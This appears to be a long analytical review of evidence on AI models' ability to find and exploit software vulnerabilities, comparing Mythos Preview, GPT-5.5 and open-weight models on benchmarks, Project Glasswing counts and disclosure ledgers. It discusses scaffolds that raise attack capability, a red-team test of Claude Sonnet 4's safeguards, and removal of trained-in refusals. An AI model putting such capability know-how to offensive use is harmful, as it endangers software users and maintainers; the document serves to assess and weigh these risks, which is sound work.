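ExploitBench varied both the model and the system around it. Lee and Brumley ran every model in the same plain set-up, then again with automatic prompts to submit what it had, wrap up or keep going. They also ran GPT-5.5 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws the model used to gain some control inside the browser engine's sandbox, and how many it took as far as arbitrary code execution.

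| Model and set-up | Some control inside the sandbox | Arbitrary code execution | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, with prompts | 22 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, in Codex | 20 | 1 | $10 |
| Mythos Preview, plain | 35 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, with prompts | 37 | 16 | $299 |

A better set-up helped GPT-5.5 a good deal in the middle of the task but hardly at all at the end. The same prompts cut the number of flaws on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early in technical failures. A scaffold that helps one model can evidently hurt another. But no change of set-up came close to making as much difference as the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which Lee and Brumley concluded "dwarfs" the help that GPT-5.5 got from Codex.

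The count varies a little with the source. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff a week later, pools the runs with and without prompts. It reports 21 of 41 for Mythos Preview and 2 of 41 for its nearest rival, which needed its maker's scaffold to reach that score. Anthropic ran the Claude models and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. Average scores make the gap look smaller because every model gets credit for the easy early steps. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 steps and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51.

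This doesn't settle the matter against AISLE, for two reasons. First, Codex is a general coding tool and the prompts were simple reminders, so nobody tested how GPT-5.5 would have done with a scaffold built by exploit specialists. Second, both systems cost between $1,200 and $1,400 per fully exploited flaw, since three attempts at each of the 41 flaws come to about $25,000 for Mythos Preview and $1,200 for GPT-5.5 in Codex. However, GPT-5.5's figure rests on a single success, and nothing in the results suggests that spending more would have raised its total to Mythos Preview's 18.

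### Finding and exploiting

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when finding flaws and exploiting them are treated as separate skills, as Epoch AI did in its June 2026 review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview. The index on which the model was about 7 months ahead of trend mostly measures exploiting, and much of the jump came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and a test of smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency).

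Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Companies with access to it reported far more vulnerabilities than before, but they also had free credits from Anthropic. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI cited AISLE's experiments as evidence that models were already good at finding flaws, and thought Mythos Preview's main advantages here were that it produced fewer false positives and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

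Those advantages come partly from the model's skill at building exploits. A model that can build a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real before reporting it. One that only reads code has to rely on reasoning, which can be wrong, as when Fort's small models confidently reported a flaw that was no longer there. This weakens Fort's case that exploit-building matters little to defenders.

The best figures on how well models find flaws come from Anthropic's own tests, which measure finding and exploiting together. In a private test on open-source software, Mythos Preview found a flaw and at least crashed the program 76.7% of the time, against 61.5% for the public model Opus 4.8. Cheng and colleagues also had models find and exploit flaws in 12 smart contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026. Mythos Preview took about $35 million in simulated money, roughly 75% more than the next model,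 largely because it was the only one to succeed on all 12. Both results suggest that Mythos Preview is ahead, though by much less than 18 to 0.

### A score belongs to the whole test

Riegler and colleagues say that a score describes the model, the scaffold and the test protocol (the test's rules, including what counts as success) together. If they are right, anyone who wants to credit one part has to vary it while keeping the others fixed.

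The test used a very small open-weight model of 1.2 billion parameters and a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws. The full pipeline, which combined the model with pattern-matching rules, hand-made test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors, found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the model cited two of the nine faulty lines and could not trigger any of the flaws. In the full pipeline, conventional tools accounted for seven of the nine, and another part had already found the one flaw credited to the model's own reading.

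The experiment is narrow, as Riegler and colleagues acknowledge. They had improved the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. They did not test a larger model, and they do not claim that systems matter more than models. An early version of their scoring code gave a false 100% because it was reading the answers from comments in the program. The experiment does show that a pipeline can get a perfect score while the model inside it contributes almost nothing.

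They also cite AgentFlow, which searches automatically for better scaffolds. With the same model, success on 89 computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. AgentFlow then used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a major browser, and the browser's maker confirmed them all. This supports the importance of systems better than the nine planted flaws do, because the target was real and the model was capable. However, the search ran on 192 specialised chips for a week, so finding a good scaffold can take a lot of computing power.

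The protocol can matter as much as the other two. In a separate experiment, Riegler and colleagues attacked the safeguards of Claude Sonnet 4 with 225 prompts, and an AI judge scored 40% of the attacks as successes. A person who read those responses found nothing in them that would help anyone do harm. Only one person read them, but three automatic graders that applied stricter rules to the same answers also gave much lower rates, between 1.9% and 11.6%.

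If a score depends on the scaffold, a developer's test gives a lower bound on what its model can do, because somebody else may build a better scaffold. Riegler and colleagues concede that this is also the best argument for restricting models, since a company that can't tell what others will get out of its model has reason to be careful about releasing it. Another argument is that most would-be attackers can't build a good scaffold, so withholding the model still stops them. Riegler and colleagues reply that the attackers governments worry about most have the expertise, and that scaffolds spread once somebody publishes them. Anyone can download AISLE's scanner, for example.

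People are also part of the system. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that security companies consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings. Software has since taken over some of that work. In the autumn, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent 372 reports to pancake, the maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing software. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake writes that every report could be tested and none looked like a false positive, and gives much of the credit to Anthropic's "private harness", which builds the program, runs it and verifies each finding. This supports Fort's view of how such results come about, even though the system is Anthropic's.

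### What each side established

AISLE showed that cheap models can recognise some of the flaws Anthropic showcased, and that a simple scanner can use such models to find new flaws in a major operating system for very little money. Vidoc Security's result strengthens the case, because Opus 4.6 failed on a subtle flaw with one scaffold and succeeded with another. Anyone who claimed in April that finding serious flaws required Mythos Preview was wrong. But AISLE's first experiment could not show that small models could do what Mythos Preview had done, though people often drew that conclusion. It did not test whether the models could search for flaws or exploit them, and most of the models failed when shown the repaired code.

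Anthropic's defenders have the stronger argument about exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench when every model had the same set-up, and neither prompts nor Codex narrowed its lead much. On finding vulnerabilities, the defenders showed that isolation had made AISLE's first test far easier. They did not show that a good system with older models would have fallen far behind Mythos Preview on the same budget, and as far as I can tell nobody has run that comparison.

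Withholding a model therefore probably delays the spread of exploit-building more than the spread of bug-finding, but the delay may be short. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months of May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has already overtaken Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and its success rate on CyScenarioBench was about twice Mythos Preview's 29.2%. Newer models have therefore passed all the ones in this dispute, and Fort's tests of small models are weak evidence of what a cheap model can do now.

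## What counts of real vulnerabilities show

A new vulnerability in real software avoids two problems that weaken test scores, because nobody planted it and there is no published solution for the model to look up or remember. Carlini and colleagues said they moved from benchmarks to zero-days partly because a model can't have learned in training about a flaw nobody knew of. Memory errors are also fairly easy to verify, because a standard tool detects them as the program runs. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs of this kind that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

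Counts of vulnerabilities found are hard to interpret. Unlike a benchmark, which has a fixed number of tasks, a program has an unknown number of vulnerabilities. Those who announce a count often don't say how much they spent, or what an older model would have found in the same code. Schneier and Lie also say that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. Even if a flaw is new to the model, the code around it probably isn't, so success on famous programs may not carry over to obscure ones.

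### What Project Glasswing reported

On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because companies often fix their own software without publishing anything.

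Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow because the company keeps a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). It listed 37,966 candidates on 2 November, up from 23,019 in May. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model has reported, and it is counted before anyone checks it, so these figures are not counts of vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates (17%) and judged 94.2% of those to be real. The firms review the most serious-looking candidates first, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

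Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 vulnerability reports and knew of fixes for 629. It had sent 3,225 of the reports directly, without having an outside firm check them first. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck.

### A better model or a bigger budget

Epoch AI looked for the effect in public records by counting high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The rise began in the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI expected the increase to grow as more CVEs reached the record.

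Epoch AI also pointed out that Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and that OpenAI was paying for similar work. The number of vulnerabilities found depends on total spending and on how many are found per dollar. If spending on AI searches rose tenfold, the number found could rise 3.6-fold even if the number found per dollar fell to about a third of what it was. The rise could therefore come from a much better model, from running the same models far more often, or from both.

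Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 and got several dozen findings. At that price, the $100 million in credits would buy at least 5,000 searches of the same size, and two severe findings from each would match Glasswing's 10,000. The partners may have spent much less than the full amount, and a finding isn't always a vulnerability, but spending alone could plausibly produce a rise this large.

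Praise from partners is inconclusive too. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so its statement doesn't show how much either company's models contributed.

A comparison at equal spending would help show whether the rise came from more money or a better model. Testers would give Mythos Preview and an older model such as Opus 4.6 the same scaffold, the same budget and the same programs as they stood before either model had searched them, because whichever model searches first gets the easy bugs. The budget should include the cost of having people sort through the findings, since fewer false positives may be Mythos Preview's main advantage. Maintainers would then judge the findings without knowing which model had produced them. If the older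 model found about as many real vulnerabilities per dollar, higher spending would explain the rise. If Mythos Preview found many more, or kept finding new ones at budgets where the older model had stopped finding any, the model would explain a good part of the rise.

### Firefox and curl

People who argue about Mythos Preview tend to cite one of two programs. Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

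Mozilla credited 271 of the April fixes, all in Firefox 150, to Mythos Preview. Outside researchers reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. Roughly a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview but went into other releases, roughly a third came from other models, and the rest came from older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore probably accounted for a little over 300 of the fixes in total.

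This is impressive, and the model very likely contributed to it. But Mozilla attributes the change both to more capable models and to its own staff becoming much better at using them. Mozilla had built a system that runs many searches in parallel, tests each suspected flaw and discards whatever it can't reproduce. The system had already found serious flaws using Opus 4.6.

Anthropic says Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But the model, the system and the amount of searching all differed between the two efforts. The comparison is also unfair to Mythos Preview in one respect, because Opus 4.6 had already found some of the easier bugs. Mozilla says swapping models in its system is trivial, so it could run the equal-spending test on an old version of Firefox more easily than almost anyone.

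The curl result was much smaller. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary* and an earlier post about the scan, says he never got his own access to Mythos. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, hardly any of which were false alarms.

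Other AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more CVEs. Stenberg saw "no evidence" that Mythos found more problems, or more advanced ones, than those tools had. He acknowledged that the other tools had been used on the code first, when it had more bugs and they were easier to find.

Many people replied that curl was a poor test because experts and automated tools had already checked it so often. The Mythos report called curl "one of the most fuzzed and audited C codebases in existence". Stenberg answered that this was the result of decades of deliberate work, and that curl still had security problems.

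In response, AISLE searched curl after the project had fixed the flaw that Mythos found, and on 24 June it announced six more vulnerabilities, each with its own CVE (AISLE, 2026). According to Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, one of them dated from March 2001.

This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos found so little because there was so little to find. Later events add to that doubt. In October curl fixed a high-severity flaw and 21 lesser ones in a single release (Stenberg, 2026). By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May. Some of the later ones may be in newer code, but it is very unlikely that all are.

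AISLE's six finds don't show that its system searches better for the same effort, because AISLE had been scanning curl since 2025 and had plenty of practice on it. Fort rejects this objection, saying that each system in effect had one attempt at the code and that neither attempt was a single run of a model. But attempts can differ in size, and nobody can say which search was more efficient without knowing how much effort each took. A weaker form of the reply about auditing also still holds, because the remaining flaws may have been hard to find even though there were many.

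The difference between 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and one in curl also doesn't measure the model's ability. Firefox is a far larger program, and AI had scanned it much less. Mozilla ran a continuous search and tuned it along the way, whereas curl received one report from someone outside the project. The two projects also use different rules for deciding what counts as a vulnerability.

### What each kind of confirmation proves

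A CVE shows only that somebody entitled to issue one has recorded a vulnerability, which may be minor. The curl project gives CVEs to low-severity flaws partly because, if it refused, someone could appeal and another body would issue them. The number of CVEs also doesn't reliably match the number of flaws. Mozilla found 316 bugs internally for Firefox 150, including 271 from Mythos Preview, and they share three CVEs, while the six flaws AISLE found in curl got six. Some browser makers don't issue CVEs for flaws they find themselves, and a few single findings in Anthropic's list have two.

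These habits matter for one of the best-known criticisms of Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in the year to 9 November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, and its figure is a useful check on Anthropic's headlines. But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. The count omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair, so 442 is a minimum, and the true total may be much higher. Epoch AI's figure of a 262% rise may be too low for the same reason.

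A severity rating is a judgement of how bad the consequences could be, so it matters who made it. The 89% agreement on severity that Anthropic announced in April was based on only 198 reports. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical, which is 69% of the real ones. Agreement was much lower in the larger sample, though Anthropic may have chosen the two samples differently.

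Maintainers have judged Claude's findings even more harshly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the published findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, suspects that the model was applying generic criteria.

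Maintainers don't share a standard for rating severity either. Mozilla rates a memory error as high severity based on how the program crashes, and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. It chose this approach because building an exploit for every bug would take time away from finding and fixing more. curl's security team ignores the usual scoring formula and relies on its own knowledge of how people use the program. Adding Mozilla's high-severity bugs to another project's therefore produces a total with no clear meaning.

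A maintainer's acceptance of a report is better evidence that a flaw is real and matters, because maintainers know what the software is supposed to do. (Anthropic's figure for reports "acknowledged by maintainer" is weaker evidence, since it only means that the maintainer replied.) Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the clearest example. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports, rating one medium and the others low. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three weren't bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it described.

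| Who judged | What they judged | Real problems | Vulnerabilities, or severe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, by May | 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 90.6% | 62.4% high or critical |
| Outside firms, by November | 6,376 findings of any severity | 94.2% | not given |
| curl, May | 5 reported vulnerabilities | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| curl, November | 45 reported vulnerabilities | 41 of 45 (91%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |

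The last row may explain why Anthropic and its critics describe the same kind of output so differently. By curl's count, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, which is close to the rate Anthropic gets from its outside firms, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. We can't infer the rate elsewhere from one project with unusually careful code, and curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities because reports were overwhelming it. Even so, the share of reports that identify dangerous flaws is probably far below the 94.2% true-positive rate.

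VulnCheck also distrusts the 94.2% true-positive rate because it rose while Anthropic was marking more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, which VulnCheck took as a sign that other people had found the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) doesn't support this reading. It defines a duplicate as a finding that turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, and duplicates count as real in the true-positive rate. Duplicates do inflate the raw totals, because they make up more than a fifth of the findings that Anthropic has listed individually.

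A working demonstration shows that the reported behaviour occurs when the program runs, and not only in the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is a security problem. The curl reports came with working demonstrations, but the maintainers classed most of them as ordinary bugs. Mozilla says that even a high-severity bug usually isn't enough on its own to compromise Firefox, because an attacker would have to combine it with others to get past further layers of defence.

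Mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong people, are harder to demonstrate than flaws that cause a forbidden memory access. Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect check when dealing with logic mistakes, because somebody has to decide what the program was meant to do.

### Proving a find without revealing it

For flaws that maintainers haven't yet repaired, outsiders have only the cryptographic hashes that Carlini and colleagues began publishing in April. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the document describing the flaw, so the flaw stays secret. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different document with the same hash either, so a later match shows that the document is exactly the one Anthropic held when it published the hash.

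Anthropic has since extended this to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each hash covers a fixed list of details, including the project, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and the ratings that Claude and the outside firm had given it by the time the hash was made. Anthropic publishes these details in stages and names the project only when the period for private disclosure ends. Because the hash covers the ratings, Anthropic can't later claim that Claude rated a bug as trivial if it had actually rated it as serious. Anthropic has also promised never to remove a hash, so outsiders can count the findings it withdraws. VulnCheck found 419 of these in the November update.

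Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the hashed files "could be empty". Until Anthropic reveals a document, others have only its hash and a promise. After that, someone still has to run the demonstration on the old version of the software to confirm that the flaw was real. Even then, the hash can't show whether the model found the flaw without human help or how many attempts it took.

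A hash proves only that a document existed by the time the hash became public. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or published the hash. Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional large batches, so the dates shown beside revealed findings didn't match the days those findings had become visible.

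This matters when more than one person finds the same flaw. Among the revealed findings in September, Garrity counted 18 that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. If Anthropic had published a hash before the patch, it could prove it already had the finding. A hash published afterwards wouldn't prove this, because the finding could have come from reading the patch.

Anthropic's 135-day deadline for revealing documents also allows delay, because a finding that Anthropic hasn't reported to the software's maker can stay sealed indefinitely. This may be unavoidable when too few people are available to check the findings, but it means that an old hash whose document hasn't been revealed isn't evidence of either success or failure.

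The ledger's biggest gap is that it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so more than 30,000 of the candidates have no entry. Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and it still is for those candidates. Hashes of successful finds also can't show how often a model fails. To prove a success rate with hashes, Anthropic would have to publish a hash of its search plan in advance, with the programs, the number of runs and the budget listed in the plan, and then release the result of every run.

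## How far open-weight models trail and what their release adds

Withholding a model gains time only until someone releases an equally capable one that anyone can download. Anthropic's case for staged access and Saxe's case against it therefore both depend on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The British and American institutes measured this in the summer of 2026 and found that the best open model was several months behind. Later tests suggest that the gap has stayed about the same, while open models have become much better at attacking networks.

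### How a gap in months is calculated

Testers measure how far an open-weight model trails by running it and a series of closed models on the same tasks. They find the closed model it matches and count the time between the two releases. If an open-weight model released in June does as well as a closed model released in February, the gap is four months.

This calculation requires judgement about which models match and which dates to compare. Two models rarely do equally well at everything, so the match depends on the test. The dates can be ambiguous because a company may offer a model on its own service before publishing the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put its Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service in October 2026 and, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The second date is the relevant one if the concern is use that no company can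 monitor.

A gap in months also has to be converted into task length to show much about ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, and open models follow the same curve *g* months later, frontier models can complete tasks 2^(*g*/4.7) times as long. That is 1.8 times as long for a gap of four months, 2.8 times for seven and 4.4 times for ten. If the gap in months stays constant, so does this ratio, but the difference in hours keeps growing.

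In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI combines many tests before it looks for a match. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(θ−δ)). CAISI rescales the result so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it about 91% of the time.

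This lets researchers compare models that took different tests. But the formula gives each model only one ability score, so a model that is good at puzzles and poor at building exploits gets a score that describes neither skill well.

### The measurements of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. AISI tested them on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and on its cyber ranges, including The Last Ones. The table also includes CAISI's result for GLM-5.2.

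| Open model | Test | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
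| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | none, as it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | more than 7 months |

AISI summarised its results as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. The last row doesn't fit that summary. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the best closed models at cyber tasks, so V4-Pro must have trailed the frontier on this range by more than seven months. The 4 to 7 month figure describes the best open model at a given time, which is the right one to watch for when an ability becomes available to everybody.

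GLM-5.2 was further behind on the ranges than on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The evidence from the narrow tasks is limited too, since only 8 of the 70 are at expert level, but the matches held when AISI reran the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens.

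Both open models were cheaper to run than the Opus models. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI bought access to the open models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs won't help much if the model keeps getting stuck at the same place.

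All the closed models in the table are older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat those jumps. In July, one could plausibly think that open models would take much longer to do so.

### Kimi K3, read two ways

The next open model seemed at first to support that view. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later. On ExploitBench, K3 completed 32.2% of all possible steps, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas those models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. But K3 completed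 all 32 steps in one of its ten runs.

Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported this as evidence of an American lead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also reported the lead but warned against complacency, quoting AISI's phrase about "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institutes' conclusions support both readings: K3 was "significantly" weaker than the best models, but it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

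These readings are compatible, because a lead is the difference between two models, while the danger from an open release depends on what the open model can do. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and by the end of July Moonshot was due to let anyone download K3, which had also completed it. But one success in ten is weak evidence of how reliable K3 is. TechInformed noted that the result shows K3 could finish the path under test conditions, but not how reliably it could attack real companies.

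The contrast between 32% and 76% also makes the gap look larger than it does in months. The institutes didn't name the leading US models, but these must have been well ahead of Mythos Preview, which had scored 57.2% in CAISI's tests earlier that month. GPT-5.5, which came out in April, had scored 40.7%, and K3 was much closer to that. On The Last Ones, K3's average of 17 steps is almost the same as the 16 that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. By AISI's method, K3 was therefore inside the range of 4 to 7 months. (Small differences between reports mean little here. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in the joint one two weeks later.)

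The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, could explain K3's weak exploit scores. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see few examples of advanced attacks. This explanation is plausible, but what Moonshot did next suggests that the weakness was easy to fix.

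### The open models that followed

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, more than twice its predecessor's score and close to what CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that an outside tester, Japan's AI Safety Institute, rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice GLM-5.2's.

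Anthropic responded with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which warned that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3 came without meaningful safeguards. According to figures from the dispute cited in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to show which is better. Z.ai had published the weights by early September, so on this measure the gap was at most five months. Anthropic has an obvious interest in warning people about a free competitor, and the conclusion also makes its decision to withhold Mythos Preview look better. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, had already found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

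GLM-5.3 was much weaker in long operations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but GPT-6 Astra had solved 9 of 10 in a similar test. In AISI's July results, open models were also closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long ones.

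Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training. It said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model had become steadily better at exploiting flaws as Moonshot trained it on security tasks and on general data that happened to include security material. Moonshot then removed the security tasks and material but kept the ordinary coding tasks. On Moonshot's own exploit test, a version trained with the security content solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model, trained without it, solved 81.0%.

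Few developers publish a comparison like this, and it deserves credit. However, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the original K3 scored 33.3% on the same test, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. The test is private, and anyone with enough computing power could try to train the removed skill back in. The jump from 33.3% also suggests that K3's weakness in July came mostly from how much Moonshot had trained it, and that distillation explains at most part of it.

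On 8 December, AISI published its own test of the new model, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took over a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version of that network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that the first network was defended by antivirus software on every machine and had weaker login methods switched off, although nobody was monitoring it for attacks.

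With so few successes, "comparable" can only mean that the test did not separate the models. Still, the gap is four months by release date, or five counting to the publication of the weights, and AISI concluded that it had "broadly held". Neither model broke into Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten in every completed run. The open models had reached the level that caused such alarm in the spring, but the frontier models had advanced further.

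### Whether the tests treat open models fairly

Most of the known flaws in these comparisons make open models look weaker than they are. AISI says it probably underestimates them slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. In July, the institutes also could not run their full set of tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, so K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the others.

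CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows how much small details of a test's setup can matter. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a short set of formatting instructions that Z.ai recommends, so CAISI used them. It may be that no developer has written equivalent instructions for hacking a network. On ExploitBench, CAISI switched on the automatic prompts that had greatly helped GPT-5.5 but hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro in Lee and Brumley's experiments. Nobody has reported whether these prompts helped or hurt GLM-5.2.

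A determined user can also modify an open model in ways that neither institute tried. CAISI did not test any model with its trained-in refusals removed, and neither institute trained an open model further for attack, which Saxe expects attackers to do. Refusals made little difference, since V4-Pro declined a few tasks and AISI just asked again. Further training might make much more difference. The published scores are therefore closer to a minimum for what a skilled group could get from an open model. The gap isn't necessarily smaller than it looks, though, because closed models also do better with more effort.

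Public tests can create the opposite error and make the gap look smaller than it is, because a model may have seen the answers in training. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI wrote and kept private. ExploitBench is public, so AISI's new ranges are better evidence for the size of the gap than any ExploitBench score, including the one Z.ai announced.

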